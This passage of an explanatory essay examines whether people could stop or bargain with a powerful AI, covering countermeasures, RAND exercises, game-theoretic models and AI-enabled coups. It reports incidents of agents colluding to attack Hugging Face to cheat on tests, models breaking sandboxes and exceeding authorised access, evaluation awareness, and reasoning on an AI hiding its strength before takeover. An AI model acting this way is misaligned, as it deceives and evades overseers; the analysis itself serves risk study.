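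People can keep this cost down with backups, such as staff who practise working without AI. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be central to national AI strategy as AI agents become part of complex economic, technical and social systems. But backups cost money every year, so a company without them can charge less until it needs them.

### Disconnecting networks

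People can stop an AI that runs in only one data centre by cutting that centre off, but they might have to shut down the internet to stop one that had copied itself around the world. Michael Vermeer, a co-author of RAND's study of extinction risk, examined an internet shutdown as one of three last resorts in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considered only technical measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and he assumed an AI so dangerous that extreme collateral damage might be acceptable.

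The United States could try to make the companies that run the internet's backbone stop announcing routes for traffic. It would have to control nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. Another target is the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, operate its 13 root servers. Vermeer thinks this approach might be more feasible, but stored copies of the addresses would keep most names working for about a day. A capable AI might also use the numerical addresses directly, since names exist for people's convenience.

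Crews could also physically disconnect network equipment. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful, since satellites and private links would remain.

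Any of these measures could make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate, but none would remove a copy already running on a computer. People would have to find the remaining copies without using the internet, and they would lose services that finance, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces depend on. A more capable AI would mainly make it harder to reach every copy, because it would be better at finding connections people had missed.

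### Courts and regulators

A court can order a company to withdraw a model. This works when a person or company will obey the order, or when the police can compel them to. It works much less well against copies on stolen servers, whose owners may not know the copies are there. An order to disconnect an AI also has no effect if the police can't enforce it by disconnecting the AI themselves or making someone else do it.

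Courts also need proof, and a hard-to-monitor AI leaves less of it. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Even with good records, finding out why an AI misbehaved takes time. METR acknowledges that fully investigating an incident's causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An AI that could establish itself elsewhere within days would do so before a court could hear the case.

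Instead of waiting for harm, regulators can require safeguards before a company releases a model, while the company still controls every copy and the law still works normally. An AI could still weaken these requirements if its operators used it to lobby against them, or if officials relied on its advice about how dangerous it was.

### Refusing to work or trade

People have bargaining power over an AI that needs them to repair its computers and run its power stations. In the extreme case Vermeer considers, the AI could keep running without human maintainers, so a strike would achieve little. No AI can do this today, and a strike might succeed if it began before one could.

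A strike would have to be nearly complete to work. If 100,000 people have the skills an AI needs and it needs only 1,000 of them, a strike that 98 percent of them join still leaves 2,000 available. The AI could offer those people very high wages, or employ them through companies that looked ordinary. An embargo by suppliers and governments would face a similar difficulty, since anyone who broke it could charge the AI a high price.

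Some strikes would also take effect slowly. If a tenth of an AI's remaining servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, more than half would still be running after six years. Electricity workers could stop the servers at once by shutting down power stations, but that would also cut power to hospitals. Strikes would work less well against a more capable AI, because robots could do more of its maintenance and people would depend on it for more of their work.

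### Military force

Soldiers could destroy a data centre if they knew where it was and obeyed the order, and if the host country allowed the attack or couldn't prevent it. Force is a strong response to an AI running in a few known places. Vermeer left out physical strikes on power and computing sites because they would be difficult to carry out worldwide.

He looked instead at the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear warhead produces when it explodes far above the ground. The pulse induces high voltages in wires. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small electronic components. But a building with metal siding and no windows weakens the field about tenfold, reducing this to roughly 50 volts. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity, and the only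 way to find out how much real equipment would fail is to set off a pulse.

Another problem is that one explosion would produce more than 75 percent of the peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time because the atmosphere needs to recover between pulses.

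Vermeer expects the pulse to do massive damage to people's own power, communications and computing, which they might need to fight the AI afterwards. An AI with shielded robots or backups might recover before people did. Without agreement beforehand, the pulse would also look to other nuclear powers exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and they might retaliate. He concludes that it may not be a viable option. If people knew where the AI was running, cutting the power to those places would probably do less harm.

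### Using other AI systems

If a rogue AI is too fast or too skilled for people to fight themselves, they might use other AIs against it. Vermeer's third option is two kinds of specialised AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

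The second kind, a hunter, may lose to a rogue AI if people place strict limits on it that its opponent doesn't have. If they give it the same independence as the rogue AI, they may lose control of it as well. Vermeer thinks computing power might make up for the limits, because people could give the hunter whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to scavenge and defend its processing power. He considers these tools more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, though they are highly speculative. They would also do less damage to infrastructure.

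Vermeer thinks none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that people would do better to combine several, plan with other countries in advance, and prevent such a crisis from arising. This gives considerable support to the claim that people could run out of responses once an AI has spread everywhere, but much weaker support to the claim that they would let it get that far. He did not assess local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, or attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though he says these are probably critical parts of any overall strategy.

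### Agreeing on what happened

RAND also tested how officials might make these decisions. In four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025, participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Seven of the officials had held or still held senior posts.

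Each run lasted two hours. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks had struck around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The facilitator asked the players how to respond and how to prevent further attacks. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories for unknown reasons. The players then had to revise their advice.

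Identifying the attacker was central because the best response depended on who it was. If it was China, the players would have treated the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they would have wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would have needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They couldn't mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. An AI could exploit this by making its attack look like a rival government's, and it would gain time even if it only made officials uncertain.

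The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They were less sure about a wide shutdown, because they doubted that the government could carry one out and didn't know which machines were most at risk. They wanted physical off switches, manual backups, communications they could trust, and a channel to China set up in advance. In two runs they also discussed what to tell the public, and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

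Many players thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. But the scenario had already given the AI control of systems all over the world, so their pessimism is weak evidence about whether an AI could get that far. The exercise is better evidence about the obstacles officials would face, several of which governments could fix. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another, more optimistic RAND paper, which predicts that engineers will be able to design practical safeguards for US infrastructure even against attacks by a superintelligence.

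In RAND's report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone detected it.

They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Governments should track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting of risks and incidents, protect whistleblowers, and strengthen the security of model weights. Developers should decide in advance who must be told about a problem and when, practise the procedure, and prepare containment measures they can use quickly. These steps would mostly help people notice a problem,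 agree on a response and act in time, but would do less about copies of an AI that had already escaped or the losses from shutting down.

### What happened in real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat, because many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible.

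*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* reports that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers", and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. The others' willingness to join is bad news for anyone who expects AIs to check each other, although these agents mostly shared a goal, and AIs built to compete might not.

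In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator called the attack "a major warning shot". Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The agents had not spread beyond people's reach, and they don't appear to have wanted power for its own sake. But by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

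Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four smaller incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

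In a separate AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after these disclosures.

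None of these incidents became a loss of control. People could still investigate the models, retrain them and change the tests. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests. In another case, a model that AISI was testing tried to cheat by reaching the institute's systems from outside, but the attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. The existing means of enforcement have a good record, but it includes only the incidents that someone noticed, and the models had much less power than the argument from domination supposes.

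Newer models have also behaved better. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of test scenarios, down from 39 percent for Mythos 5. If this reflects better training, developers may be able to correct such behaviour about as fast as capabilities grow.

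The improvement might instead reflect models' better recognition of tests. Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed about which of these explained the improvement in models after Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped Mythos 5.2's behavior in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much of the improvement would remain if a model believed that people were no longer watching or could no longer stop it.

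## Whether a stronger AI would take from people or trade with them

An AI that could override people would still need a reason to do it. A large company could ruin the café beside its headquarters, but the company's employees usually buy lunch there instead. Step 3 of the argument from domination therefore holds only if the AI has a motive for using force that outweighs whatever it would lose by doing so.

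### Why almost any goal gives a reason to want power

The motive people usually suggest comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same things as means to those goals. An AI that wants to prove theorems and an AI that wants to sell shoes could both use more computers, and neither is likely to achieve its goal if someone switches it off. Bostrom named five such sub-goals, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists as self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and more resources. Later writers added keeping one's options open. On this view, an AI could want what people own, or want to stop them from switching it off, without disliking them.

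Several philosophers doubt that this shows as much as it seems to. J. Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires would bias an agent towards certain choices without guaranteeing any of them. *The Veto Variable* points out that his analysis still finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices later. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that neither the informal argument nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking support a version of the instrumental convergence thesis strong enough to predict catastrophe. An AI that merely prefers more computers to fewer might be content to rent them instead of taking them from people.

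Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea but thinks it may not predict much, because we often can't say which of two options would give an agent more power until we know what it wants. A laboratory and a bank, for example, give power over different things. But Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The AI in step 2 is such an agent, so these criticisms are more reassuring about ordinary AI models than about one that could defeat every means of enforcement.

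In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates when an AI would gain more by seizing control than by cooperating. Suppose an AI receives one unit of reward at each time step, values the next step's reward at 99 percent of this one's, and faces a 1 percent chance per step that people will shut it down for good. If it cooperates, it can expect reward worth about 50.3 units in total. If it seizes control, it loses some reward once, then receives reward worth 99 units with no risk of shutdown. The AI therefore comes out ahead by seizing control if the one-time loss is less than about 48.7 units.

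This model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt got the AI shut down at once, a takeover would need a better than 51 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, even if the AI lost nothing by trying. The result also depends heavily on the threat of shutdown. If the chance of shutdown per step is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, a takeover is worthwhile only if the AI loses less than about 8 units in carrying it out, and if there is no chance of shutdown, it is never worthwhile. People's ability to shut the AI down is one of their main means of enforcement, but in this model it is also the AI's only reason to attack them.

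The AI in this model can only fight or carry on under the threat. Saklakov leaves out anything the AI might gain by making a deal.

### The case for trade

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, argues that most AIs would do better by trading with people than by fighting them, even if their goals were nothing like ours. If the law let an AI that wants only paperclips own property and sell its work, it could earn wages and spend them on paperclips, and a more capable AI would earn more. To seize the factories instead, it would need a secret plan and probably allies who kept the secret. If the plan failed, people might switch the AI off. Even if it won, the fighting would destroy some of the factories and power stations it wanted.

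Barnett also thinks AIs would have their own reasons to protect people's property. An AI with long-term plans needs stable rules, and if AIs joined together to rob one group, each would have to worry about being robbed next. Newer models will also make every AI obsolete, and an AI that expects this has a reason to support a rule against robbing the obsolete, much as working people support pensioners' property rights because they expect to grow old. People who owned land or shares could then live comfortably on the income, even if nobody needed their labour.

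He doesn't claim that this would work with every possible AI, since one that valued theft for its own sake would still steal. If AI transforms the economy this century, Barnett has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 percent.

A huge gap in intelligence doesn't by itself rule out trade between people and a stronger AI. A common retort is that people don't trade with ants, but the main obstacle there is that nobody can explain an offer to them. Ants could do plenty of things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving pests off crops, or leaving the kitchen. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, so they could live on a few dollars' worth of sugar. An AI could explain an offer to us, and we could understand it and keep our side of the bargain.

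The ants would also have to be the cheapest way to clean the pipes, though. They would lose the job if a small robot could do it for less, or if a breeder could produce ants that worked harder for less sugar, much as people bred wolves into dogs rather than bargaining with them.

### Why two sides that prefer peace can still fight

Barnett relies on *Rationalist explanations for war*, in which the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight, since war harms both sides and they would do better to agree on a settlement beforehand. Suppose an AI and humanity dispute a prize worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability p, and the war would do each side damage worth c. The AI can expect p − c from fighting, and people can expect 1 − p − c. Both therefore prefer peace if the AI's share of the prize is between p − c and p + c. If p is 0.5 and c is 0.2, that range is 0.3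 to 0.7.

Under Fearon's assumptions, there is always some bargain that both sides prefer to war, but it may not be a good one for people. If the AI is certain to win and would lose the equivalent of 1 percent of the prize by fighting, it will accept no less than 99 percent. People can then get at most 1 percent, the same amount the AI would lose in a war. If the prize were the world's land, that would be too little, since housing everyone at Bangladesh's population density would take about 4 percent, not counting farmland. If the prize included the rest of the solar system, the AI could leave people the whole Earth and give up very little. But it would have to start from Earth, and Earth's land and energy would be most valuable to it before it had any elsewhere.

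Some of these bargains also amount to extortion. If an AI threatens to release a virus unless people hand over their savings, both sides prefer payment to the virus, so the payment counts as a peaceful settlement in the model. The AI could then repeat the threat.

Fearon also assumes that neither side likes to gamble, which seems reasonable for most governments but might be wrong for an AI. Suppose an AI's project needs nearly the whole prize, so it values any share at its square, and half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole to it. If each side has an even chance of winning a war that costs it 0.05 of the prize's value, the AI would need a share of about 0.67 to stay at peace, and people would need 0.45. Those shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no split would satisfy both. They could toss a coin for the prize instead of fighting, but then the loser would have to hand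 everything over.

Even where a good bargain exists, the two sides may not reach it, because each may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If two states dispute $100, a war would cost each $20, and each is certain it would win, then each will demand at least $80. They can't settle this by talking, because each has a reason to exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's forces were better than Russia believed. Russia had no reason to trust Japanese announcements about them, and Japan would have been less likely to win if it had explained how it planned to do it. An AI would have the same difficulty, because if it proved its strength by revealing a flaw in the electricity grid, engineers would fix the flaw.

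The other main reason is that a side may be unable to guarantee that it will keep a promise. Suppose the AI and people will divide a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. A war now would settle who gets both. The AI's chance of winning is 0.2 now but will be 0.9 later, and a war reduces each side's total by 0.1.

| Outcome | People's total | AI's total |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 | 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
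| Peace, on the best terms people could hope for | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| A binding deal | 1.6 | 0.4 |

If people wait, the AI can offer them at most the whole first prize now. Later it could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it will leave them at most 0.2 of the second. People can therefore get at most 1.2 by waiting, which is less than the 1.5 they can expect from fighting now. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 1.6 and the AI 0.4. But under that deal the AI would have to leave people at least 0.6 of the second prize when it could get far more by breaking its word. Without someone to enforce the deal, people have no reason to believe the AI would keep it.

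People start the war in this example because, like the declining states Fearon describes, they fear the peace they would have to accept later, not because they expect the AI to attack. An AI that understood this would want to look weak, or at least harmless, until its chance of winning had risen.

A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first but only 0.4 if people did, and each side would still lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. The AI needs at least 0.6 of the prize to give up its chance to attack first, and people need at least 0.5, so no division satisfies both.

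Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in both of these problems and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Computing power also affects future bargaining power. If people gave an AI a data centre to keep the peace, the AI would be stronger the next time it asked for something.

### Bargaining between people and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI with broadly human capabilities. He expects bargaining to fail more easily between people and AIs than between states. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has experience of a war with AIs, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information. The balance of power could also shift very quickly, because more data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability and AI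 systems might improve themselves.

Goldstein adds that a war with an AI may be hard to keep limited. Enemies often restrain themselves by settling on an obvious line that both can respect, such as a border or a rule against bombing cities. He calls these lines focal points. But an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so if it agreed to spare human cities, people would have nothing similar to spare in return.

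His remedies include measuring capabilities better, designing AIs that analyse information as people do, limiting how fast capabilities grow, and giving AIs territory or a place in democratic politics. The example above shows how a limit on capabilities could help. If the AI's later chance of winning were 0.5 instead of 0.9, people could get as much as 1.6 by waiting, more than the 1.5 they expect from fighting. But people would have to be confident that the limit would hold. Territory would give an AI something to lose, but people would also find it much harder to switch off an AI there.

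One reader of Goldstein's introduction objected that neither humanity nor AI would act as a single side. Goldstein replied that the theory needs only one AI, or one group acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Another reader thought AI might be more like a hurricane than a rival, with nobody to negotiate with. That comparison seems unlikely to fit a system that can write a contract, but an AI could negotiate and still have goals that no offer from people would serve.

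### Contracts and property for AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law could make peace more attractive to both people and AIs. Under present law an AI is property, and its owner may switch it off or retrain it at will. An owner whose AI shares 40 percent of their goals would rather have one that shares 80 percent. If the AI can foresee its replacement, it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

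They don't think legal duties alone would help, because an AI that already expects people to delete it has little to fear from a fine. A right not to be switched off would give the AI security only by taking control away from people, and the AI would have reason to doubt that people would keep respecting the right as the AI grew more capable.

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies can. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use on its own projects. Courts can enforce a contract like that, but they couldn't enforce a treaty in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach there would be no one left to sue. Each contract leaves both sides slightly richer, and the prospect of billions more contracts might make peace worth more than victory. The AI would also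 own property that a court could take away, so the threat of a fine would begin to deter it.

Trade can prevent a war even if it makes nobody more trustworthy. In the two-period example, fighting now leaves people 0.3 better off than waiting on the best possible terms. If trade during the first period were worth more than 0.3 to them, they could prefer to wait. Preventing war is harder later, when the AI has a 0.9 chance of winning, because the AI would then have to expect more from continued trade than from trying to take everything.

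Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to moderately powerful AIs, which might lose a war and so have a reason to avoid one. They accept that a much more powerful AI might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Their proposal is therefore a way to keep the peace before step 2 becomes true, and it doesn't challenge step 2.

An AI could also spend its lawful earnings on becoming powerful enough to ignore the law. Salib and Goldstein consider this less likely than it might seem, because the AI would be giving up valuable trade. They also suggest that the law could punish AIs for accumulating too much power. But someone would have to notice the accumulation, and courts would have to act while they could still make the AI obey.

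The AI has reason to be suspicious too. If AIs became very rich, voters might well support a government that confiscated the AIs' wealth. But people would then lose the benefits of future trade, and the prospect of that loss is the main reason for an AI to trust a promise of property rights more than a promise never to switch it off.

### When the AI is too strong to punish

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) examines the case that Salib and Goldstein set aside. He imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own. Thompson then removes people's protections one by one.

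At the start, people can still punish theft. The AI would most like to steal zinc and go unpunished, but it would rather buy zinc than be punished for stealing it. So it trades as long as people would lose more by letting a theft go than by punishing it. Otherwise, people's threat to punish theft isn't credible, and the AI steals.

Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that it has equally strong rivals. If it takes too much zinc, people can move to a rival's territory and produce zinc there. The AI never pays for zinc, because theft is always cheaper, but it may take only part of the zinc so that people stay.

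People might also have nowhere to go, because the rival AIs collude or because one AI is far stronger than the rest. For this case, Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators. A ruler who expects to stay in power has an interest in how much the subjects produce, because the ruler can tax it every year. Suppose a monopolist AI could take everything and get 6 this year, but only 1 a year afterward because discouraged people would produce less. Or it could tax them moderately and get 2 every year. If the AI values each year's income at 80 percent of the previous year's, both plans are worth 10. If it values future income more than that, taxing is better.

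Thompson thinks a monopolist AI would probably pass this test, because software has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies in the future. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people felt safe enough to produce more. Some AI safety researchers want to train AIs to care only about the short term, in the hope that they will be less inclined to resist shutdown. Thompson warns against this because such an AI, if it became too strong to punish anyway, would have no reason to leave people anything.

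The last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from people, so it doesn't care what they produce later. Thompson bases it on research about traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI will steal any large stock of zinc that people build up, so they produce only what they need for themselves, and the AI can get more only by paying in advance. If a delivery of zinc is worth 4 to the AI and it could get 3 by doing something else instead, it will pay as long as it values the later delivery at 75 percent or more of an immediate one. Otherwise it ignores people, and they stay poor.

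Unlike a strike, this threat works without anyone organising it, because anyone who produces a surplus will lose it. But the AI in this model can't force people to work, and a real one with the same power probably could.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't impose credible sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. This is a useful correction to the view that power and bad goals guarantee disaster. But the outcomes he counts as avoiding catastrophe can still be dreadful. He says the monopolist's reasoning also applies to slavery, in which a patient AI would give its slaves food, education and medical care for as long as that increased what it could extract from them. The AI would respond to their objections only when those objections affected production.

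### Whether people's output would stay worth having

All of this assumes the AI wants what people produce. Thompson defends the assumption in a footnote, using the economic principle of comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at producing zinc and have an even larger advantage at designing spacecraft. An hour it spends on zinc is an hour it can't spend on spacecraft, so it gains by leaving the zinc to people. Salib and Goldstein use the same principle to argue that human work could stay valuable for much longer than many expect.

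The principle of comparative advantage is sound, but it concerns how to divide work between parties who will both be present. It doesn't show that the AI gains by having people there. People need land, food and energy, which the AI could use for something else. Suppose the most it can take from people without discouraging them from working is 2 units of output a year, and that its own machines would produce 3 units a year with the land and energy those people use. The AI then gains 1 unit a year by displacing them, even if they work hard and have a comparative advantage in producing some goods.

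In this case, the patience that would stop an AI from plundering people would also make it more willing to displace them. Suppose displacing them would cost the AI 20 units of income once and bring in 1 extra unit every year. If the AI values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, the extra income is worth 10 in total, and it leaves them alone. At 99 percent, the extra income is worth 100, and it displaces them.

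Thompson's other protections also weaken. Moving to a rival doesn't help if the rival would also rather have the land, and a threat to stop producing zinc has little effect on an AI that would prefer people to stop and leave. He discusses an AI that has no use for human goods but harms people as a side effect, for example through pollution, and suggests people could pay it to do less harm. Here they would have to offer more than 3 a year, and they can sustain only 2. Credible sanctions would still protect them, but the monopolist case assumes they have none.

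A stronger AI could easily gain more by trading with people than by taking from them. Today's AI depends on people to build and repair its hardware, so displacing them would destroy far more than it gained. Human work would also keep its value while AI labour was scarce, because using a machine for a person's job would take it away from more valuable work. But if an AI could build another machine for less than it costs to support a person, it could replace that person without giving up the more valuable work. Cheap energy or materials from space might make the land people live on less important to the AI, though it might also find more uses for land as it grew.

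Barnett compares people in a world run by AI to today's hunter-gatherers, who are too few and too weak to obstruct anyone else's plans. Yet farmers and states took most of the land where hunter-gatherers once lived, usually because they wanted it, not because its inhabitants threatened them. His point about the rule of law is more reassuring. If displacing people made other AIs fear for their own property and refuse to trade, an AI's loss from doing so might rise from 20 to 200, and even the very patient AI would leave people where they were. But the AIs could instead agree to protect only AIs' property, much as colonial courts protected settlers' property while letting settlers take other people's land.

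## How a small group could use AI to the same effect

A small group could gain the position described in the argument from domination by directing an obedient AI against everyone else. Few rulers have come close to that position because they needed other people to carry out their orders.

### Why rulers have had to listen

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken over from President Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they were holding at his holiday home in Crimea. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. They sent hundreds of tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, climbed onto one outside the Russian parliament and called for a general strike, and state television showed him on the tank that evening. Some tank crews joined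 him. The plotters wanted Alpha, a KGB special unit, to storm the building, but its officers refused. On 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out, and the coup collapsed.

The plotters failed partly because they needed tank crews, commandos, broadcasters and workers, and enough of those people would not cooperate. The plotters also hesitated and planned badly.

AI could replace such people one group at a time. If software had edited the evening news, viewers might never have seen Yeltsin on the tank. If AI had run the mines and power stations, a strike would have stopped very little. Driverless tanks would have had no crews to change sides, and armed drones could have attacked the parliament without Alpha. Until robots could do that work too, the plotters would still have needed technicians to fuel and repair the machines, and those technicians could have refused.

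Plotters don't have to replace everyone, either. Suppose a coup needs the work of 5,000 soldiers and only 1,000 would obey. The coup would fail, but if drones let each soldier do the work of five, those 1,000 would be enough.

Refusal would also work differently in an automated army, because copies of a single AI model would mostly respond to an order in the same way. In Moscow, soldiers and officers made up their own minds, and each refusal made the next one easier. An automated army ordered to attack a parliament would either refuse as a whole, which is a stronger check than any human army provides, or obey with nobody left to refuse. Whoever trained the model would control a decision that thousands of soldiers once shared.

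### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It describes three ways this could happen, which need different conditions and call for different safeguards.

A head of state or a general could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to them. The AI would have to be good enough to do those jobs, and the leader would need the authority to install it without legislators or courts stepping in. This need not look like a coup while it is happening, since each replacement might save money or lives. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want governments to set rules for their own use of AI in advance. Such rules could require military AI to obey the law rather than any individual, and prevent one official from controlling most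 of the automated forces.

The leaders of an AI company could instead build a hidden loyalty to themselves into its systems. They might sell robots to the army that pass its security tests but later take part in a coup. The robots would not have to make up the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. Once AI does most of the work of building new AI, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to its successors. Proposed safeguards include auditing AI for hidden loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

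Audits and the use of several suppliers both have limits as safeguards. A secretly loyal model that recognised an audit, as some models already recognise tests, could behave well until the audit ended, so auditors would need to inspect how the company trained the model as well as what the model does. Suppose a buyer uses three independent suppliers, each with a 10 percent chance of selling compromised AI. The chance that all three are compromised is only 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 10 percent to 27 percent. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the sound systems can stop the compromised ones.

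The third way is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might have AI far better than anyone else's at developing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup. This requires a large gap between the best AI and the next best, which could open quickly if the leading developer used its AI to speed up its own research. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers share their strongest systems with several other parties, enforce rules against misuse that also apply to their own senior staff, and accept more government oversight.

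MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also treat takeover by people as a separate danger from takeover by AI. They propose spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. They warn against leaving the problem for a later superintelligence to solve, because some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before it exists. That seems right, because people have much more reason to agree to limits before they know who will come out ahead.

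### When income no longer depends on people

Even without a coup, leaders might stop listening to the public. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that states and companies care about ordinary people largely because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that taxes wages has a reason to build schools, since educated workers earn more. If AI did the work, the government could live off taxes on AI companies, and schools would bring it no return.

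Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", in which countries with abundant oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil provides about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when rich countries' government revenue starts to look like Saudi Arabia's. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and because AI could also replace the people who run the government and the army.

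Oil income doesn't always lead to neglect, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, on whose work Drago and Laine draw, explain such differences by the threats rulers faced. Where a revolt was a real danger, rulers provided public services to prevent it.

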